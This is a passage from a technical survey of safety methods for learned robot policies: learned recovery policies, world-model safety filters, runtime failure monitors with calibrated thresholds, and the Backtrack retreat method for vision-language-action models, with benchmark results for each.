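An alternative is to learn the value from experience. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting state. The reset policy's learned value Q(s, a) estimates how well the reset would go if the robot took action a in state s. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q is the probability of a successful reset, much like the inner part of the formula for δ-safety. If Q for a proposed action falls below a threshold, the robot does not perform it and the reset policy takes over. If the reset fails too many times, a person has to reset the scene.

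In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that could knock a puck out of its reach needed half as many manual resets as one trained in the standard way, and eventually performed as well. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many as with standard training, and also performed better in the end because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

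The value estimates were least reliable in states the robot had not visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of 20 value networks with different starting weights. With a single network, the puck-pushing arm failed to learn its task and still needed many manual resets. All the tests were in simulation, where the program can check directly whether a reset succeeded. The method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot pushed a block out of reach or broke a wine glass.

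*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement to return to the start. It trains a network called a safety critic to estimate the probability that the robot will soon violate a constraint, such as by touching an obstacle. The probability is discounted, so later violations count for less. When the estimate for an action proposed by the task policy exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over with an action meant to reduce the risk. The task policy is trained to complete the task, and its training data are relabelled as if the action it proposed had caused whatever happened next, even when the recovery policy acted. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

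Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations. In six simulated settings, *Recovery RL*'s ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method. It was about 3 times as high on a physical surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not get the robot out of it.

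Both methods require a robot to encounter danger before it can learn to avoid it. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. *Recovery RL* moves much of this experience to before training, when the researchers collected examples of violations, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough in one simulated task, but the method did much worse without any such data. Collecting violations is reasonable when the obstacle is a plastic block, but teaching a robot how glass breaks in this way would require breaking some glass.

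### Reachability inside a world model

Nakamura and colleagues combine learning with the reachability calculation. Their latent safety filter uses a world model to predict the results of actions, so after the initial recordings the robot can learn which states make failure unavoidable without entering them again. "Latent" refers to the world model's compressed representation of what the robot senses. They build the filter in four steps.

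1. They record the robot acting in many ways, including some failures, and train a world model on the recordings. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent, and a second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action.
2. They label the images in which a failure is visible. A classifier learns from these labels to output a margin ℓ, which is negative for failures.
3. They compute V with the same recursion as before, but with the world model in place of the true dynamics f. A latent contains hundreds of numbers or more, so a grid is out of the question. Reinforcement learning on predicted sequences approximates V instead, and also produces a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest V.
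4. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small threshold there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy acts.

Nobody has to write a formula for spilling or demonstrate how to recover from a near-spill. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe sequence, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks had begun to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

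Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where they could compute the correct answer. The filter classified states from images as safe or unsafe almost as accurately as a version given the car's exact position. It kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for the other version. In the block task, the filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20% of 50 trials and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

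The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data included 1,000 sequences of random motion, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. To create a policy that needed filtering, the researchers trained it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. With only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 55%. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

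The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed on two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer and more papery. In one of these cases it began to intervene but could not prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old one, while the part of the world model that predicts motion had not been trained on how they moved. A storeroom robot could have the same problem with two cartons that look alike but slide differently.

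*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the approach to a real walking humanoid, which used a camera-based filter to avoid obstacles. The filter ran on an external graphics processor.

### Escapes that physics does not allow

A world model can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model of a simulated car, trained on data that did not show what happens when the car enters a forbidden region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere.

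The reachability calculation is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it assumes the robot will take the best available action. One false prediction of an escape is enough to raise V for a state, and then for the states that lead to it. The filter may therefore allow the robot to approach a real hazard.

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats uncertain predictions as failures. They train an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the next latent, and measure how much the networks disagree. The measure is designed to separate disagreement caused by a lack of data from randomness in the world itself. The new margin is

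min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where z is the latent, u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold set from held-out recordings and κ is a positive scaling constant. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, even if the predicted image looks harmless. V then falls for the states leading there as well, so the filter steers the robot away before it reaches the unfamiliar region.

In 1,000 simulated trials, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. "Unfinished" means time ran out before the arm succeeded or failed.

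| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter, but it overrode the policy about five times as often, and many of the trials in which it prevented a failure ended with the task unfinished. The measure of disagreement matters, because the filter in the last row, which also avoids ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left the policy completing the task less often than it did with no filter. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse when a real arm played Jenga, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary latent filter did.

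### Learning from prediction errors

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and suddenly travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed, and the car hit an obstacle while using UNISafe.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's prediction error at every step, as the distance between the latent it predicted and the latent the encoder computes from the new camera image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction. The filter searches this region for the latent with the lowest V and judges the proposed action by that worst case. While the predictions are accurate, the region stays small and the filter rarely interferes. When the car reached the slippery zone, the error jumped, the region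 grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

In a simulated task, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate in these conditions and far fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter. It also left more trials unfinished, partly because the original policy had never learned to resume the task after an intervention. An override can thus take a frozen policy into situations its demonstrations didn't cover, where imitation-trained policies are least reliable.

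Cao and Bansal then ran 480 hardware trials in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded successful and failed throws and counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. When the camera images reached the world model about two-thirds of a second late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. Its search for the worst case took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the other filters needed but within the arm's limit of 67 milliseconds.

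The method can respond to an error only after observing it, so its filter starts with the largest allowed region and shrinks it as observations accumulate. This helps on the first few steps, but if a carton of glass breaks at the first unexpected touch, the method observes the prediction error only as the damage occurs.

### Safe and unsafe states that share a code

Other filters refuse too many safe actions because they must treat a safe state and an unsafe state alike when both have the same latent. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* quantifies this problem by dividing recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latents and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If a filter makes one decision per cell and refuses every unsafe action in the data, the overlap is a proven minimum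 for the share of safe actions it refuses. For example, if 40 out of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, the filter must refuse at least those 40.

The test used a simulated ball in a maze with one randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed came from its own sensors, but the block appeared only in the camera image. With the world model's ordinary latent, the overlap was 96% to 97%. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, it fell to 44% to 46%. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training made little difference.

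A trained classifier can make finer distinctions than one decision per cell, so the real filters were less cautious than these minimums suggest. When set to miss about 2% of unsafe actions, the filter on the ordinary latent refused 30% of safe actions, and the filter on the separate encoder refused 16%. Where a route to the goal existed, the planner reached the goal in 72% of trials without a filter, 39% with the first filter and 72% with the second. Contacts with walls fell from 37% of trials to 1% with the first filter and 6% with the second. The experiments covered only one environment and one world model, but the explanation applies to any encoder that learns to predict images and not to record danger. For a frozen VLA, the results suggest giving the filter its own encoder.

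### Training with a filter and running without it

In CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues use a barrier filter mainly to train the policy. During reinforcement learning in simulation, the filter corrects the robot's unsafe actions, and a reward penalty discourages the policy from proposing them. After training, the policy runs without the filter. The researchers wanted to avoid a filter on the physical robot because noisy state estimates make such filters hard to use.

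They compared combinations of filter and penalty on a simple navigation task with obstacles, testing each in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, probably because the filter corrected every bad proposal and nothing in training penalized the policy for making them. When policies run without a filter, most of the benefit comes from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented violations during training, and policies trained with it also learned faster. With random disturbances added to the motion and no filter at run time, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with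 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the trained policy steered around obstacles even when a person commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. But Yang and colleagues wrote each barrier function by hand, for example as the distance from the foot to the next step. The method also changes the policy's weights, so it cannot protect a policy that has to stay frozen. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 92.7% of runs, which is good for a policy that once depended on one, but it failed about seven times as often as with the filter on.

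### What a guarantee covers

The classical design guarantees that no command the policy could give will lead to a violation, provided the model of the robot is correct. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this guarantee is void if the real system differs significantly from the model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that guarantees from precomputed switching rules depend on the accuracy of the certificates behind them. An engineer can check the model of a robot braking on a flat floor by measuring how quickly the robot stops.

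No comparable measurement exists for a world model with millions of weights. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution for V would only ensure that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Their actual filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the failure classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, also calls such filters empirical safeguards, meaning that they are supported by tests rather than proof.

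Some newer methods come with theorems, but these often bound something other than the chance of an accident. UNISafe's threshold limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but not how many real dangers it misses. Cao and Bansal bound the share of time steps on which the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance. With the settings from their tomato experiment, the theorem gives at least 75% confidence that this share is no more than 62% over 100 steps, or about seven seconds. They state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's interventions can break the theorem's assumption that new runs resemble the recorded ones.

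The bound in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* is closer to what an engineer wants because it limits the probability that the filter accepts an unsafe action, provided that new hazards resemble those used to set the threshold and that the backup works. However, the limit applies to each unsafe proposal separately. If it is 2%, a policy that proposes ten unsafe actions on one trip could have an 18% chance of getting at least one past the filter, assuming the errors are independent.

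The limit also applies only to the average over all kinds of hazard. In the maze, the filter on the ordinary latent accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, which its encoder had failed to record.

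## Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A learned policy has no output that indicates failure, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, which computes a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm can make the robot retreat, ask for help or stop. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that such monitors work at larger scale than proofs made before deployment but give weaker guarantees.

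Robot monitors measure at least four different things, and each can be high while the others are low. People often call the robot "confused" whichever of these raises the alarm.

| What the monitor measures | A case where only this is high |
|---|---|
| Novelty: the input is unlike the training data | The storeroom has new wallpaper. The policy steers by the floor and the racks, so it drives as before. |
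| Disagreement: networks trained on the same data propose different actions | A part can be held by its handle or its rim. One copy of the policy learned to use the handle and another the rim, and both grips work. |
| Inconsistency: the policy keeps changing its own plan | Three identical parts lie side by side. The planned target switches between them a few times before the arm picks one up. |
| Predicted failure: the attempt resembles earlier failures | The part is oily. The robot has handled many like it and dropped most of them, always with the same smooth motion. |

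The oily part is familiar but dangerous. A carton containing glass that looks just like the empty cartons in the training data is worse, because there is nothing to make any of the four scores rise before the robot crushes it. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that some scenes may look simple but be hard for the policy, for example because of complex contact between objects.

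### Why a network's confidence can stay high

The obvious monitor would read the policy's own confidence. Some VLAs choose each action from a list of options and compute a probability for each one. With two options, the probability of the preferred one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the difference between the network's raw scores for the two. In many networks, these scores keep growing roughly in a straight line outside the range of the training data. Suppose the options are "pass on the left" and "pass on the right", x is the carton's distance in metres from the middle of the aisle, and the network has learned m = 2x from cartons up to 1 metre off-centre. At 1 metre, its confidence is 88%. At 5 metres, it is 99.995%, although the network has never trained on such a case. Training corrects misplaced confidence only at the training examples, so nothing pulls the probability back towards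 50% elsewhere. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, which leaves no room for "neither".

Many newer VLAs produce continuous movements from random noise and give no such probability. An engineer can sample several actions and measure their spread, but the samples can also cluster tightly around a wrong action.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's confidence can reveal failures. It measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50%. Four scores based on the model's output probabilities reached 44% to 54% on a VLA called OpenVLA, and 47% to 69% on another model, π0-FAST.

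### Novel inputs

Reconstruction error was an early way to detect novelty. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), Richter and Roy used it for a robot that fell back on cautious driving in visually unfamiliar places.

1. Train a network to compress each training image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code.
2. While the robot runs, compress and rebuild each camera image, and measure the difference between the original and the copy.
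3. If the difference is larger than for nearly all familiar images, treat the scene as novel.

A network trained only to reconstruct images of grey racks will reconstruct patterned wallpaper badly, so its reconstruction error rises. This error measures how unusual the image looks, which may have little to do with whether the policy will work there.

Later detectors compare the policy's own compressed features, which may leave out details that do not affect its actions, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), two simulated robots succeeded in closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared image features with those from earlier successes flagged all of these successful runs as failures. A detector of this kind did well in another task, pushing a T-shaped block, because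 unfamiliar shapes usually caused failures there.

### Disagreement between copies of a policy

Networks trained on the same data give similar answers where there are many examples, but their answers can differ elsewhere. The safety filters of Seo and colleagues use this effect in world models. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues apply it to flow-matching policies with a score called velocity-field disagreement (VFD). In these policies, a network turns random noise into an action by moving it in small steps, computing the direction and speed of each step.

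1. Fine-tune two copies of one pretrained policy on the same data, shuffled differently for each copy.
2. At each decision, draw random noise and let one copy turn it into an action in ten steps.
3. At every step, compute the velocity that each copy would give the same point. Square the difference and multiply it by s/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the process completed.
4. Repeat with the copies' roles swapped and with more noise samples, and average the results.

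Late disagreements count more because the weighting factor rises from about 0.1 at s = 0.1 to 9 at s = 0.9. The team proves that for exact velocities, the weighted total equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The tests of VFD used the simulated block task, LIBERO-Plus and a real arm that stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer. The real-arm tests added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background. VFD had a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag. It did not flag 81% of successes, which implies it flagged roughly 63% of failures. Two novelty detectors left only 58% and 54% of successes unflagged. On the real arm, using four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but increased the extra computation time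 per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

*"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (Technical University of Munich, November 2026) describes a VLA-driven robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person. The researchers then retrain it on the situations where it was uncertain, which they say reduces the training needed by up to 20%. The press release names Römer and Angela Schoellig, who also worked on VFD. In the VFD experiments, choosing new demonstrations by disagreement raised average success on three real tasks to 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative using the same number of demonstrations.

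Copies that share a pretrained model and a data set can make the same mistake, as the world models in Cao and Bansal's car simulation did.

### Inconsistent plans

Sentinel, a monitor by Agia and colleagues, looks for two kinds of failure. The first is erratic behaviour, which needs a fast detector because the robot can knock things over. The second is when the robot steadily does the wrong thing or does nothing, which usually leaves more time for detection.

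The fast detector, called STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out the first 8 and then plans 16 more. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments. STAC samples many versions of each plan and computes a statistical distance between the two groups of samples for the overlapping part. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. STAC compares groups of samples because a policy may have two good options. If half the samples pass the carton on the left and half on the right both times, the distance is small, even if the two plans the robot picks go different ways.

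Sentinel's slow detector sends a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, a video of the run so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model then classifies the robot as failing or not failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond.

The table compares the detectors on the box task, with familiar and unfamiliar boxes combined, and on 20 runs in which a real robot pushed a chair. A false alarm is an alarm at any point in a successful run.

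| Detector | Box failures caught | Box false alarms | Chair failures caught | Chair false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the policy's actions | 26% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o with video | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Sentinel (STAC and GPT-4o) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

STAC did much worse in simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, catching 44% of failures. Adding a vision-language model raised this to 93% but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

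A policy's samples can also be vague without changing from one plan to the next. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures this vagueness by entropy, which is low when the samples form a few tight groups. Suppose half the samples move 10 centimetres left and half move 10 centimetres right. If the range between those two points is divided into eight equal bins, the samples have an entropy of 1 bit. Samples spread evenly across the range would have a higher entropy, 3 bits, but a lower variance.

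The FIPER monitor raises an alarm only when both input novelty and entropy are high, with each score summed over a short recent window. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 91% of failures, with false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. A stricter threshold for the combined version cut false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%. The combined version suits an engineer who wants the monitor to ignore harmless visual changes, such as new wallpaper, but it will miss any failure that shows up in only one signal.

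### Features that predict failure

To train SAFE, Gu and colleagues run a VLA on several tasks and label each run only as a success or a failure. At every step, a small network takes the numbers in the VLA's last hidden layer and outputs a value between 0 and 1, which SAFE adds to a running total. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond.

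The researchers held some tasks out of training to see whether the SAFE detector would transfer to them. Its ROC-AUC on these tasks averaged 78% across the simulated benchmarks, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The researchers also tested it on a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a door and unfolding a cloth, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each. SAFE again did best on held-out tasks, but no method had a ROC-AUC above 64%.

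In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) also read a VLA's hidden features. In one set of simulated tasks, all their monitors separated failures from successes perfectly. On a real robot, their best monitor had a ROC-AUC of 84% and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. They had only about twenty runs to test on, so the plausible range for the ROC-AUC was 64% to 100%. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that engineers must refit this kind of monitor for each policy, whereas one that watches the robot from outside can work with several.

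### Setting the threshold

All these scores need a threshold. STAC, VFD, FIPER and SAFE set theirs by conformal calibration on successful runs. This limits the false alarm rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The simplest version uses the highest score from each successful run.

Suppose the highest scores in nine successful storeroom runs were 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 23 and 31, and the engineer accepts false alarms in 20% of successful runs. With n runs and an accepted rate δ, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Here that is position 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 23. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten runs. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability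 of 2 in 10.

With few calibration runs, the method can guarantee a low false-alarm rate only if the threshold is so high that the alarm never sounds. Agia and colleagues calibrated on ten successful chair runs, so the lowest limit they could otherwise set is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the old runs and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. A new room violates this assumption. Suppose its lighting adds 8 to every score without affecting the policy. The nine runs would then have scored between 19 and 39, with five above 23, and the false-alarm rate would rise from about 20% to more than half. A change that lowered the scores would make the alarm miss failures.

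Gu and colleagues observed this problem when they set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones. On three of five benchmarks, SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed.

Even when the premise holds, the guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee about catching failures would also require failed runs for calibration.

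### Recalibrating in a new place

One solution is to recalibrate with successful runs from the new setting. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues used 20 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Another is to adjust the threshold online, after every successful run:

new threshold = old threshold + η(e − δ).

Here e is 1 if the run caused a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 20% and η = 5, a false alarm raises the threshold by 4 and a successful run with no alarm lowers it by 1. In the room with different lighting, two false alarms in a row would raise the threshold from 23 to 31, the right value for that room.

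Adding up the adjustments over n successful runs shows that the share of false alarms equals δ plus the total change in the threshold divided by ηn. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the share approaches δ even if the runs are not exchangeable.

This guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so it does not cover the first carton in a new aisle. Applying the rule also requires knowing which alarms were false. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded unless a person checks or lets it continue. Letting it continue is reasonable on open floor, but not when the robot is about to lift a carton that may contain glass.

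### Detecting failure by the clock

The way researchers score monitors can make them look better than they are. Many tests end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing robot continue until time runs out, so an alarm that only counts seconds can score very well. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such an alarm on the recorded runs of several published monitors.

For the T-shaped block, the clock's balanced accuracy was 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER. When the clock raised its alarm, 94% of the successful runs had already ended and all of the failed runs were still going. It therefore classified 94% of the successes and 100% of the failures correctly, which averages to 97%. In 816 new simulated runs with a frozen VLA, ending each run at success instead of at a fixed time was enough to raise the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

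The same problem affects Sentinel's results. With its own alarm rule, the clock reached 90% on the real chair, compared with 75% to 85% for versions of STAC and 95% for GPT-4o. In ten simulated settings of the block task, Li and colleagues also looked only at runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit. By that point, STAC's balanced accuracy was 49% to 63%. On the same test, FIPER scored 53% for the block task and 55% to 67% for three other tasks.

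Elapsed time is still useful to an operator, because a robot that takes too long has often got stuck. FIPER also did better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, where elapsed time never significantly beat it. Gu and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In simulated tasks that end at success, they compared all runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest run.

Li and colleagues then tested how much camera images improve a monitor that already uses the robot's joint positions and commands. In 1,248 simulated runs of two tasks, adding the images raised the ROC-AUC by 0.35 percentage points, less than the 2 points the researchers had set as the smallest useful gain. They conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated useful warning at the onset of a failure. A late alarm could still help the storeroom robot get out of a dead end, but it would come too late to stop it crushing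 a carton.

### Known failures and new ones

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that needs only the instruction and camera images to trigger recovery while the robot works. Its visual networks first train on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, partly by predicting what the cameras will show after a given command. The whole monitor then trains on runs in which people have marked the current phase of the task, any failure and the moment of completion. The monitor assesses a short sequence of images in about a fifth of a second.

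In 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in either test. With only 40 real trials, however, the true rate of unnecessary recoveries on the real robot could still be as high as about 7% per trial.

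RoboMonitor relied heavily on labelled examples. On a harder set of recordings, its average precision in detecting failures rose from 46% after training on 52 labelled runs to 72% after 100. Average precision is high when a monitor ranks real failures above harmless moments. All the test tasks also appeared in the labelled training data, so these results do not show how well RoboMonitor would detect failures on an unfamiliar task.

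SAFE's tests on held-out tasks are better evidence of transfer, but a policy can fail at a new task in a way the detector has already seen. In one simulated benchmark, π0-FAST's hidden features were similar when it failed at different tasks, mainly because it tended to fail by moving the arm erratically into strange positions. A detector that has learned this pattern can recognise it in a new task. On the real robot, the features of failed and successful runs were much harder to tell apart. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

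A direct test would hold out a whole kind of failure, for instance by training a detector on missed grasps and dropped objects and testing it on crushed ones. SAFE's experiments held out tasks instead. Monitors such as Sentinel and FIPER are calibrated only on successes, but they can still detect a failure only if it shows up in the input, the planned actions or the progress of the task. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel's two categories of failure may not cover every case. For example, if a robot cracks a glass inside a closed carton and carries on smoothly to the shelf, its plans stay consistent, the task appears to progress and the camera shows an intact carton.

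## Retreat: retracing motion and returning to familiar states

When a monitor raises an alarm, one traditional response is for the robot to go back, as a Nav2 robot does when it reverses 30 centimetres. With a learned policy, going back can mean retracing the robot's recent path or moving towards states that resemble the policy's training data.

Retracing motion and returning to a familiar state often lead to the same place, because a run usually starts somewhere familiar and drifts away from it. They would have led to different places in one test from *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025). A robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to place a cup on a saucer, and in some trials it started with neither object in view. In one such trial, the frozen policy moved the arm the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. Retracing that path would have returned the arm to its starting pose,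 with both objects still out of view. Sun and Song's method instead tilted the camera down until the cup and saucer came into view. The arm had not been in that position during the run, but the demonstrations contained many similar views, and the policy completed the task.

Retracing could be the better choice in the storeroom. If the demonstrations mostly show clear aisles, the familiar view nearest to the robot's position in front of the carton may be the clear floor beyond it. Moving towards that view would drive the robot into the carton, while retracing would take it back over floor it has just crossed.

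### How Backtrack retraces a path

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) presents a retreat method for frozen VLAs. Landeg and Tambe reason that the robot can control the position of its own arm, but putting a displaced object back is itself a manipulation task. Backtrack therefore reverses only the arm's motion and then runs the policy again.

1. A small network called the failure-prediction head reads the VLA's internal features, as SAFE does. It outputs the probability that the run will fail, and updates this each time the VLA plans a new chunk of actions.
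2. While the policy is in control, a buffer stores the arm's movements.
3. If the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold t, the controller pauses the policy and replays the stored movements in reverse. A fixed retreat lasts a set number of steps. An adaptive retreat continues until the prediction falls below a second, lower threshold, within a minimum and maximum length.
4. The policy resumes. During a cooldown of 50 steps, the controller ignores further alarms, so that it does not immediately retreat again from the state it has just left. After three retreats in one run, it stops intervening.

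The buffer stores the arm's actual motion, which may differ from what the policy commanded. If the policy commands a movement of 5 centimetres but a shelf stops the arm after 2, reversing the command would pull the arm back 3 centimetres too far. The controller also replays the gripper's commands, so a retreat that goes back past a grasp opens the gripper roughly where it had closed.

Training the head requires no demonstrations of recovery. Landeg and Tambe ran each frozen policy about 8,000 to 20,000 times and labelled moments from each run with the run's final outcome. They sampled successes and failures equally from each set of tasks, because otherwise the head would have learned mainly from the tasks that the policy fails most often. The head adds less than 1% to the policy's size.

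The experiments tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs). SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion) generate continuous movements from noise, while π0-FAST (3.5 billion) generates actions as a sequence of discrete symbols.

| VLA | Threshold t | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.97 | Adaptive, 50 to 150 steps, until the prediction falls below 0.2 |
| π0.5 | 0.99 | Fixed, 50 steps |
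| π0-FAST | 0.90 | Adaptive, 25 to 100 steps, until the prediction falls below 0.3 |

### What Backtrack achieved in simulation

The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. Tasks in the Long suite have more steps than those in the other suites. The table gives each policy's success rate without Backtrack, followed by the percentage-point change when Backtrack is used. Each success rate comes from 2,500 runs.

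| VLA | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 84.6% (+5.1) | 94.7% (−0.2) | 92.7% (+1.3) | 61.0% (+7.4) |
| π0.5 | 98.2% (+0.2) | 99.2% (+0.2) | 95.8% (+1.2) | 94.7% (+1.6) |
| π0-FAST | 90.9% (−0.4) | 96.8% (−0.2) | 92.2% (+0.3) | 85.3% (+7.1) |

On the Long suite, Backtrack reduced the number of failures by 19% for SmolVLA, 30% for π0.5 and 48% for π0-FAST. The policies had twice the usual time limit both with and without Backtrack, so extra time does not explain the reduction. Doubling the limit had raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of their five random seeds for the Long suite. On the other two seeds, Backtrack's gains were 7.2 points for SmolVLA and 7.4 for π0-FAST, but only 0.7 for π0.5.

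SmolVLA also improved on MetaWorld, a second simulated benchmark. It succeeded in 72.3% of runs without help, and all twelve combinations of settings raised that rate by 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

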